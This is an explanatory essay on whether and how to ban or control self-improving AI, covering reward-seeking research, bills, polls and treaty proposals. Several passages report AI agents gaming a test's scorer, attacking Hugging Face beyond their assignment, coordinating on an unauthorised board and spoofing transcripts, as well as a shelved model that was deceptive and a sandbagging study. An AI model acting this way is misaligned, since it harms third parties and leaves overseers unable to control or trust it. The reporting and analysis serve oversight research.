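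These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The rise was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built models to favour one party, and the method usually identified that party. But a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests.

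The result may not carry over to other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

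How could an aim spread if nobody rewards it? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

Here z is 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that kind of response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader, and that these score a bit better on average. Training then multiplies them by 1.1 and the rest by 0.9. Their share rises to 55% after one round and 88% after ten, even though the grader never looked at the reasoning. Training can make a trait more common just because the trait tends to occur alongside something that earns reward.

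In December 2026 Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. It sets out a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion from a toy model. If they are right, a company that trains its agents on as many kinds of work as possible is also making reward-seeking more likely, and a reward-seeking AI that does AI research might pass the trait on to the models it helps to train.

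*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked in a 2025 Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. These were preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable so that it doesn't learn to break rules in general. Højmark and colleagues regard inoculation prompting as only a partial fix.

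### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, in separate sandboxes (computing environments meant to be sealed off). The agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

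OpenAI let two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked them to examine. They thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. This is a serious problem for oversight, because supervisors rely on transcripts to find out what agents did.

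OpenAI's report came out on the same day in August. It concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The failure was therefore partly human, and OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they reached anyone else if it had taken these signs seriously.

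Better alarms wouldn't explain why the agents behaved this way. Their interest in the scoring program looks a lot like reward-seeking, but that alone doesn't establish the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would like outside investigators to find out, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address that. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that no US federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents. Lawmakers have since cited the attack in proposed bills.

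The agents were taking a hacking test, so attacking computers was closer to their assigned work than it would have been for an agent writing training code, but Hugging Face was not part of the assignment. Principle 22 calls for "control measures", and keeping a system inside its test environment is one of the most basic.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

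The control worked in this case. OpenAI had set a standard, tested the model against it and accepted a commercial cost when the model failed. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the test delayed the company's progress but didn't end it.

The case has limits as a precedent. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so a company under more financial pressure could have decided differently. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a developer from using the model in its own research, a gap the Venice statement also left. Finally, OpenAI caught a model that misbehaved during testing. A thorough reward-seeker that had worked out what the tests rewarded would have behaved well, and OpenAI might have released it.

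### What overseers can still see

A capability threshold is not much use if a model can hide its abilities. AISI confirmed that models can deliberately and subtly underperform on a test when told to. By late 2025, it had not detected any model doing so on its own initiative. AISI could detect underperformance in small models from their internal activity. That method was less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task, and so was reading the model's outputs and written reasoning.

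Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Hobbhahn (2026) also notes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. So there is far more AI-led research to watch than at the start of the year.

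AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that no other monitoring method can yet fully replace reading it. In the same week Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text already support monitors in everyday use but are not reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

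### Present safeguards and safeguards in principle

Many of these failures happened because developers did too little to prevent them. The clearest evidence comes from safeguards meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. AISI has found a way past them in every system it has tested, but in two tests of different models six months apart, the time its experts needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Across models, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the safeguards held up, and AISI thinks most of the rest depends on how much work the developer put in. OpenAI's missed warning signs fit the same pattern. OpenAI had not done everything it could, so the events of July 2026 do not show that nobody can contain such agents.

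Some safeguards may weaken as models improve, however hard the developer works. Reading a model's reasoning is useful only while the model writes it down, and a model that understands its situation better is also better able to guess what a grader wants. This is roughly why people can be relaxed about today's models but worry about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

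The evidence can't show that safeguards must fail on a much more capable system, because nobody has such a system to test. Success on weaker models doesn't show that safeguards will hold on a stronger one either, especially if the stronger model behaves well only when a task looks like a test.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can pass an honesty test for the wrong reason, but also that researchers can detect this by changing what the model believes and watching what it does. This required retraining copies of the model, including unreleased versions, with OpenAI's cooperation. Principle 22 doesn't require a developer to give anyone that access.

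## Why did campaigners and scientists turn to prohibition?

Campaigners turned to prohibition mainly because they came to think controls would arrive too late and competing companies would not restrain themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause voluntarily, and none of the leading ones did. The institute and ControlAI have since appealed to legislators and voters. The scientists who met in Beijing share several of the campaigners' reasons, but they would allow self-improvement that humans approve and help with. Some of the arguments for a ban support one with that exception better than a total ban.

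### Acting before the loop closes

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to act before it is too late to intervene meaningfully. Laws take years to pass, and AI may improve faster once AI systems do most of the research. If a government waits for clear proof of danger, the systems could have changed completely by the time its law takes effect.

How much this matters depends on whether returns to research diminish. In a simple model, AI software takes a year to become twice as good, and each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If a government needs two years to pass a law and starts immediately, the software doubles twice and is four times as good when the law passes. If the government waits for five doublings before it starts, the software doubles another five times, and the law applies to systems 32 times as good as those that prompted it. But if each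 doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, a government that waits for five doublings sees only about one more before its law passes. Someone who agrees with Benthall about diminishing returns therefore has much less reason to hurry.

Governments could also pass a law today that takes effect only when AI systems reach some capability threshold. But somebody would have to notice when they reach it, and outsiders such as METR already struggle to measure the relevant abilities. This is a good reason to set the threshold low and make companies disclose more, but a weaker reason to ban everything at once.

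Anthony Aguirre, who helped to organise the 2017 conference and now runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that restricting AI too early would do much less harm than restricting it too late. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his long essay Keep The Future Human, he describes an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing". He reasons that almost everyone would still get the benefits of superintelligence if people waited until they could build it safely, whereas nobody could undo a disaster. Aguirre thinks that people would lose surprisingly little by waiting, because narrower "Tool AI" could still speed up medicine and physics. He concedes that some cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

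The harm from waiting can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved every one of them, which is very generous to the case for rushing. Then 7.5% of the people alive today would die because of a ten-year wait. If only people alive today count, the wait is worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 7.5 percentage points. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept the wait for a smaller reduction. But a wait only lowers the risk if people use the time to work out how to make AI safe, and a ban doesn't ensure that they will.

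### Small errors over many generations

A self-improving system has to pass on its aims every time it builds a successor. If each generation keeps the intended aims with probability p, the chance that n generations all do so is p^n. Even if p is 0.95, the chance that ten generations all keep the intended aims is only about 0.60.

The usual reply is that people can find and correct faults between generations. If they catch and fix a share c of the faults, the chance that a generation ends up with the right aims rises to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). The last column of the table uses c = 90%.

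| Chance that each generation keeps its aims | Generations | Chance that all do, without correction | Chance that all do, if people fix 90% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The calculation assumes that the generations are independent and that the odds stay the same. Neither is likely to be exactly true. If every generation uses the same training method, and that method has a 95% chance of always working and otherwise never works, the chance that all ten generations keep their aims is 95%, not 60%. But the odds may get worse as systems become more capable and harder to understand. If the chance that a generation keeps its aims starts at 99% and drops by one percentage point each generation, the chance for all ten is 57%, slightly lower than with a constant 95%.

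Correction makes a huge difference in the table, so the dispute is about c, the share of faults caught. In a closed loop, the only available checker is another AI system. If the checker has a fault, it may well miss the same fault in the successor. Even with people involved, c could be a lot lower than 90%. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested was honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and an ordinary test could easily miss a fault like that. If people catch only half of the faults, the chance for ten generations at 0.95 is 0.78.

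This is a strong argument against the closed loop, and it fits the Beijing clause well, which requires human help. It doesn't fully justify ControlAI's rule that no AI may improve another. That takes a further assumption, either that human checks will fail too or that people will gradually stop making them. The second is plausible, given that Anthropic's staff already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

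### Who has to prove what

Aguirre wants developers of autonomous AI to provide guarantees, by which he means a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. A figure such as 0.99 is not useful without that reason. He points out that other safety-critical industries already publish such figures, for example the average time between failures.

ControlAI would require companies to show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it. That is stricter than the Venice procedure, under which developers need a full safety case only before they deploy a model. Under ControlAI's rule, a company would have to satisfy the regulator even before using a new model solely for its own research. Stuart Russell made a blunter version of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, when he said that developers might find it too difficult to prevent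 unacceptable behaviour, and that this was no excuse.

The obvious objection is that nobody could meet such a standard for self-improving AI. Suppose a company says that its systems keep their aims 99% of the time when they build a successor. To support this with the usual 95% confidence from its track record alone, the company would need about 300 successes in a row, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is roughly 0.05. To get that record, it would have to run the loop hundreds of times, which is what it needs permission to do.

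The evidence would therefore have to come mostly from theory. Aguirre hopes to get it through formal verification, which means building a program with some property, such as that a human can shut it down, and then proving mathematically that it has that property. He says that people can already do this for quite short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI to extend it to far more complex ones, though he admits that this is very ambitious. Better proof software also won't by itself solve the problem of defining the property, since "it still wants what we intended" is much harder to write as a theorem than "a human can shut it down".

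A company that cannot prove its system safe may, with some justification, call the requirement a ban, because it works as one until somebody can meet the standard. After that, it works as a licensing rule. Drug regulators also put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and they regularly approve drugs. A demand for proof therefore doesn't settle whether the rule should be a ban or a system of controls. ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs makes no exception for systems proven safe. To defend it, ControlAI has to argue either that no evidence would ever be good enough or that regulators would be too easily fooled.

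### Bright lines

Principle 22 let each company decide what "strict" meant. Campaigners prefer a prohibition partly because it leaves companies less room for interpretation. People with very different politics can agree that a particular act should never happen, even if they would argue for years about the right safety standard. A prohibition is also harder to weaken gradually, because even the first exception violates it, whereas a company can ask to relax a standard in small steps that each seem reasonable.

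Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, made a similar point by citing the companies' own promises. His office's statement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes Meta as promising to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely without safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The statement criticizes all three companies for not taking meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is hard to judge from outside, because each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and Sanders's partner on a bill to ban superintelligence, said that letting companies set commitments by their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’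 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Self-improvement is hard to define clearly, and the people who want to forbid it disagree about whether human approval makes it acceptable and whether it includes an AI that writes training code for a different model. One way to avoid this problem is to restrict something easy to count, such as the operations used to train a system. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that Sanders's bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold that ControlAI used for its licences.

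A fixed limit on training compute goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the gains Patel and Han measured from better data and better designs can be multiplied together, a company in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power it needed in 2019 to reach the same result. After a similar period of progress, a system that now takes 10^25 operations to train could take far fewer and fall well under the limit.

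Legislators can keep the rule current by letting an official change the number, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. But companies can then lobby over the number every year, which leads to the erosion that the bright line was supposed to prevent. Clarity is a better argument for banning autonomous replication, since a working copy either exists or doesn't.

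### The pause letter and the problem of rivals

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety protocols. Signatories included Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk.

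The letter shows that the institute was losing faith in its own principles as a voluntary code. It quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", then said that this was not happening and that labs were in an out-of-control race. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree to a pause. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that July.

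Campaigners concluded that voluntary restraint fails under competition. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to companies that don't, and it may doubt that its own pause makes anyone safer. The labs ignored the letter asking the whole industry to stop for half a year, but this is only modest evidence for the campaigners' view, because the labs could have had other reasons. Some people at the labs didn't think that models slightly better than GPT-4 were dangerous, and they may have been right. Companies also sometimes hold back on their own, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that delayed one product by weeks, a much smaller step than the letter requested. Company leaders now seem to accept much of the campaigners' argument, since several have asked governments to set the pace of development for everyone.

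The same reasoning creates a problem for a national ban. If companies can't risk stopping alone, perhaps countries can't either, and a ban in the most careful country would let the least careful one catch up. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump treats the matter as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September 2026.

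Whether the objection succeeds depends on how likely the winner is to keep control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful country values controlling superintelligence at 1, a world without superintelligence at 0.5, its careless rival controlling superintelligence at 0, and people losing control of it at −10. The careful country has an 80% chance of keeping control of what it builds, and the rival has a 70% chance. If both race, each is equally likely to build superintelligence first.

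| What the two countries do | Chance that people lose control | Average value to the careful country |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0% | 0.5 |
| Only the careful country builds | 20% | −1.2 |
| Only the careless rival builds | 30% | −3.0 |
| Both race and stay as careful as before | 25% | −2.1 |
| Both race, and haste costs each of them 10 percentage points | 35% | −3.15 |

With these numbers, the careful country does best if both stop, and it has no reason to cheat once it trusts the other to stop. If the rival will build superintelligence whatever happens, joining the race is better than standing aside (−2.1 against −3.0), unless racing makes both sides about nine percentage points more likely to lose control. So the objection is strong against a ban in one country with no prospect of an agreement, but very weak against a ban that both countries join and can check. A government that is at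 least 96% sure of keeping control would build superintelligence even if its rival had stopped, because the average value of building then rises above 0.5. Confidence in keeping control is probably the biggest difference between people who talk about a race and people who want a ban.

Aguirre, at the pessimistic end, argues that uncontrolled powerful AI would take power rather than give it, so a race between the United States and China only determines "which nation superintelligence gets first". He wants the US government to launch an Apollo-style programme to build controllable, secure AI systems instead, along with hardware security mechanisms on the chips. This is a good answer if superintelligence is uncontrollable, but a government that expects to control it could object that he assumes the point in dispute.

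ControlAI accepts that countries must eventually enforce international rules, but answers that individual nations should restrict AI at home first and then build pressure for a treaty. The Sanders–Casar bill would combine a domestic ban with international agreements, cooperation among allies and export controls. How much a country risks by going first depends on its lead. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If that is true, a short American pause would not hand China the lead, although Trump drew the opposite conclusion.

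### From researchers to legislators and voters

The Asilomar principles and the Beijing red lines began as agreements among experts. ControlAI thinks ordinary politics is the right place to settle the question, and its Direct Institutional Plan has two steps. Supporters first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform "every relevant person in the democratic process", including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a position. ControlAI counts automated AI research among the technologies to prohibit.

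The group tried this first on British lawmakers. In less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties publicly supported the campaign. ControlAI says this was more than one in three of those it had briefed, which suggests it had briefed roughly 60. That is an impressive rate for such an unusual cause, though lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest. The supporters also endorsed something milder than ControlAI's own rules. According to ControlAI, they recognise that AI poses a risk of extinction and support binding regulation of the most powerful systems, a position that someone who prefers controls to prohibition could easily endorse.

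ControlAI next wrote a bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the bill would prohibit superintelligence in the UK, "monitor and restrict" its precursors, and start moving the country toward leading negotiations for an international agreement. The wording on precursors is softer than in ControlAI's policy briefs, which would prohibit automated AI research.

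The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would ban systems able to seriously damage national security by displacing or getting round human authorities. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", but an AI that improves itself without threatening human authorities would not count as superintelligent under the bill. Penalties could include large fines or prison. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

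The Future of Life Institute changed its audience as well. In 2017 it surveyed the people attending a conference, most of whom worked on or studied AI. For *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* it brought in trade unions, churches, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, reports that they wrote the declaration over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. The institute also began an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which were all due to elect a senator that November.

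### What the poll can show

The institute polled the public on the declaration. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. It found that 76% agreed with forbidding AI systems designed to copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction.

That question covers four things at once. A person who dislikes the idea of AI controlling nuclear weapons but has never thought about self-improvement would naturally agree. The result therefore doesn't show how many voters would ban self-improving AI on its own. The wording also differs slightly from the declaration, which forbids systems "designed so that they can" do these things, while the poll asked about systems "designed to" do them, which is closer to the 2017 Asilomar text.

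The survey's margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1, but weighting the answers to match the electorate made it larger. The survey was as precise as a simple random sample of about 435 people, which is still enough to show a large majority.

A more serious problem is that voters liked controls just as much. In the same survey, 77% agreed that highly autonomous AI systems should require review before development and independent oversight with genuine authority. The poll is decent evidence that Americans want AI companies restrained, but not that they prefer a ban to strict licensing, because the institute didn't ask them to choose between the two. When it did offer a choice, the alternative was fast progress with few heavy rules, which only 10% preferred.

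Support for banning superintelligence was slightly lower. The institute found that 69% of voters wanted to prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it, while 9% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Large majorities of both Kamala Harris's 2024 voters (89%) and Donald Trump's (73%) chose the institute's overall vision of AI under human control.

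### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar cited the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence that companies were losing control of their systems.

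The bill combines three of the four kinds of rule. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with no exception for consent or safeguards. It would also place a moratorium on other systems above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies could then develop advanced AI under controls. They would need a charter from the department, have to submit their plans before development, and need final approval before releasing a system to the public.

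People who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the office calls the "corporate death penalty". Wilkins says the bill could also ban employees from the industry for ten years.

Reports differ on whether the bill that Sanders and Casar announced would forbid self-improvement. The one-page summary they released with it doesn't mention self-improvement, but the bill refers to a system's ability to modify its own functions. Roll Call says that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and lists this ability among them, along with deceiving humans and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Stan, citing the official section-by-section summary, describes the ability as a warning sign to watch for. A ban would stop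 the work, while a warning sign might only lead the department to look more closely.

Even on the stricter reading, the clause would cover less than ControlAI's, because an AI that trains a separate successor hasn't necessarily modified its own functions. In the weekend run, where an agent builds a new model without help, a company could argue that the agent itself hadn't changed. The moratorium would still stop the run if training the successor took 10^25 operations or more, but that limit would also stop a team of human engineers from training the same model.

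The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the day they published it, and Axios reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said the system might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The summary's definition might therefore have banned a product already on sale. Stan says that the bill as introduced defines superintelligence as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which is a stricter standard. A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

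The bill has some support inside the industry. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, also backed the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not back the ban, preferring "a more measured approach". He had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, so even people who sign a call for prohibition may hesitate over a particular law.

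By November the bill was numbered H.R. 10538 in the House of Representatives and had the support of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Congress had not passed it by early December. Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Their prospects improved when Democrats won both houses in the midterms. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party plans many AI bills for the new session, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda on "day one". It is unclear whether moderate Democrats agree. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

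Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. None of the scientists' and campaigners' documents had proposed such a moratorium on self-improvement. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the federal standards agency NIST track these capabilities, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

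### The Global Call's deadline

The Global Call wanted governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they have not announced one, and the goal will almost certainly go unmet.

The main obstacle was political opposition rather than a dispute about where to draw the lines. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly, where the campaign had begun a year earlier, that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington that week. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban on superintelligence, while Khanna called for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

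## What would a ban cover, and could anyone check it?

Some of the proposed bans on self-improving AI would cover much of an AI company's work that others would allow, and compliance with any of them would be hard to check. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell from outside a data centre whether a person or an AI chose an experiment.

### Six activities under four wordings

Suppose a company that builds frontier models does these six things:

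1. A researcher accepts an AI's code suggestions while writing a training program.
2. An AI reviewer approves changes to the training code before they take effect.
3. A model writes text that the company uses to train its next model.
4. An agent spends a night tuning a small model with nobody watching.
5. An AI designs the next frontier training run, and a manager reads a summary and signs it.
6. An AI system designs, trains and tests its own successor with no human contribution (a closed loop).

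The table applies four of the texts to them, taken literally.

| Activity | Asilomar Principle 22 | IDAIS Beijing | ControlAI, "No AIs Improving AIs" | Pro-Human Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | Probably not covered | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| AI reviewer | Unclear | Depends on who wrote the changes | Forbidden | Depends on who wrote the changes |
| AI-written training data | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
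| Overnight tuning | Probably not covered | Not covered | Forbidden | Unclear |
| AI-designed run, signed by a human | Strict controls | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Closed loop | Strict controls | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The three prohibitions agree only on the closed loop.

Even the code suggestions, which look like the easiest case, seem to break ControlAI's rule. The rule has no minimum contribution, so a few lines of AI-written training code would be enough. ControlAI could reply that the researcher is the one developing the model, because the researcher decides whether to accept each suggestion. But the manager who signs off on the frontier run also decides whether to accept what the AI proposes, and could use the same defence.

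Anthropic already uses something like the AI reviewer. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which human engineers had missed. ControlAI's wording has no exception for such reviews, even though they make the code safer. The Beijing clause and the declaration allow the reviewer if engineers wrote the changes. If another AI wrote them, it's possible that no human has read the code, and the company would have to show that people took part somewhere else.

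Overnight tuning is more autonomous than the activities above it, yet the Beijing clause does not cover it because the resulting model is weaker than the agent. This exemption seems sensible unless the agent finds a training method that also works on large models. In Anthropic's April 2026 project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, but a later one might. The declaration, by contrast, forbids designing systems that *can* autonomously improve themselves. An agent that can tune a small model overnight might be able to tune a copy of itself, so the declaration could forbid the agent even if its work is harmless.

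The signed training run is the hardest case. The manager approved it, but the Beijing clause also requires assistance, and reading a summary provides little. If the manager's staff chose the data or changed the design, the run would probably satisfy the clause. The declaration forbids only autonomous self-improvement and doesn't define "autonomously", so the company could argue that a run that needs a signature to start isn't autonomous. Under Principle 22, it could present the signature as one of its strict controls.

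The newer *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), published in July, would permit even the closed loop under some conditions. It states that no organisation should start, and no government should permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor it and, if needed, halt it. This is a control rather than a prohibition, because a company with good monitoring and an off switch could go ahead. An off switch also works only if somebody is willing to use it. A commenter on ControlAI's plan pointed out that a company might hesitate to shut down its own model because doing so would be costly. The commenter suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

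### The dispute over found systems

When ControlAI announced its plan *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter suspected that the rule "No AIs improving other AIs" wasn't worth including. The commenter thought that the rule would protect against few dangers that the plan's other conditions missed, and that it would be too unpopular to implement or, if ControlAI softened it, too weak to be useful.

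ControlAI replied that the rule covers only systems that are found, and exempts AI and other code written by humans. The group said this spared most innocuous software and significantly reduced the policy's burden, since the rule applied to only "a very small subset of all AI activities". The counterargument was that nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, run on weights found by optimisation, so the rule is "still fairly onerous" if the definition covers them.

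Both sides are partly right. The definition exempts most of the world's software, which is written by hand, but almost nothing that an AI company cares about. It also limits only which *systems* the rule covers, while most of the rule's burden comes from which *acts* count as improving them. All six activities in the table involve found systems, so the definition would not change any verdict in ControlAI's column.

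The critic's dilemma is real. Read literally, the rule forbids a reviewer that catches security flaws, but an exemption for AI help that a human accepts could allow the signed training run. The claim that the rule would add little protection is weaker now than in October 2024, because AI systems do far more AI research.

### Approval in name only

The Global Call for AI Red Lines faced a related problem in 2025. Supporters defended a red line on self-improvement as a way to stop companies before they reach superintelligence. A sceptic pointed out that companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate other models, so the line might have to target only fully autonomous self-improvement. A company could then comply by having a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, which might barely slow an intelligence explosion.

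Suppose, for example, that an AI system needs 30 days to produce a successor, and a manager needs one day to read a summary and approve it. The approval makes each generation take about 3% longer. If a team instead spends 60 days repeating the main experiments and testing the successor, each generation takes three times as long. The team might also find a reason to refuse, which the manager reading the summary probably wouldn't.

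A useful consent rule would therefore have to specify what the approver sees, how long they have to review it and whether they can refuse without losing their job. A regulator could also slip faulty designs into the queue and count how many the approvers catch, as airports test their screeners with fake weapons. None of the prohibitions with a consent exception includes similar terms or tests.

Another option is to measure how autonomous a laboratory's research is and forbid anything above a certain level. That requires a scale, and autonomy varies so much between tasks that a single number for a whole company would be misleading. The sceptic suggested ignoring research methods and setting the limit at a dangerous level of ability, measured for instance by a test of running a small business or managing a software project. This is closer to what people fear, but a company would find out that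 it had exceeded the limit only after training the model, and a model may be able to underperform on purpose.

### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

A lawmaker can avoid much of this by regulating what AI research needs instead of self-improvement itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky. In a version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues presented the treaty as what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice.

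The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. The draft has limits on training, measured in operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
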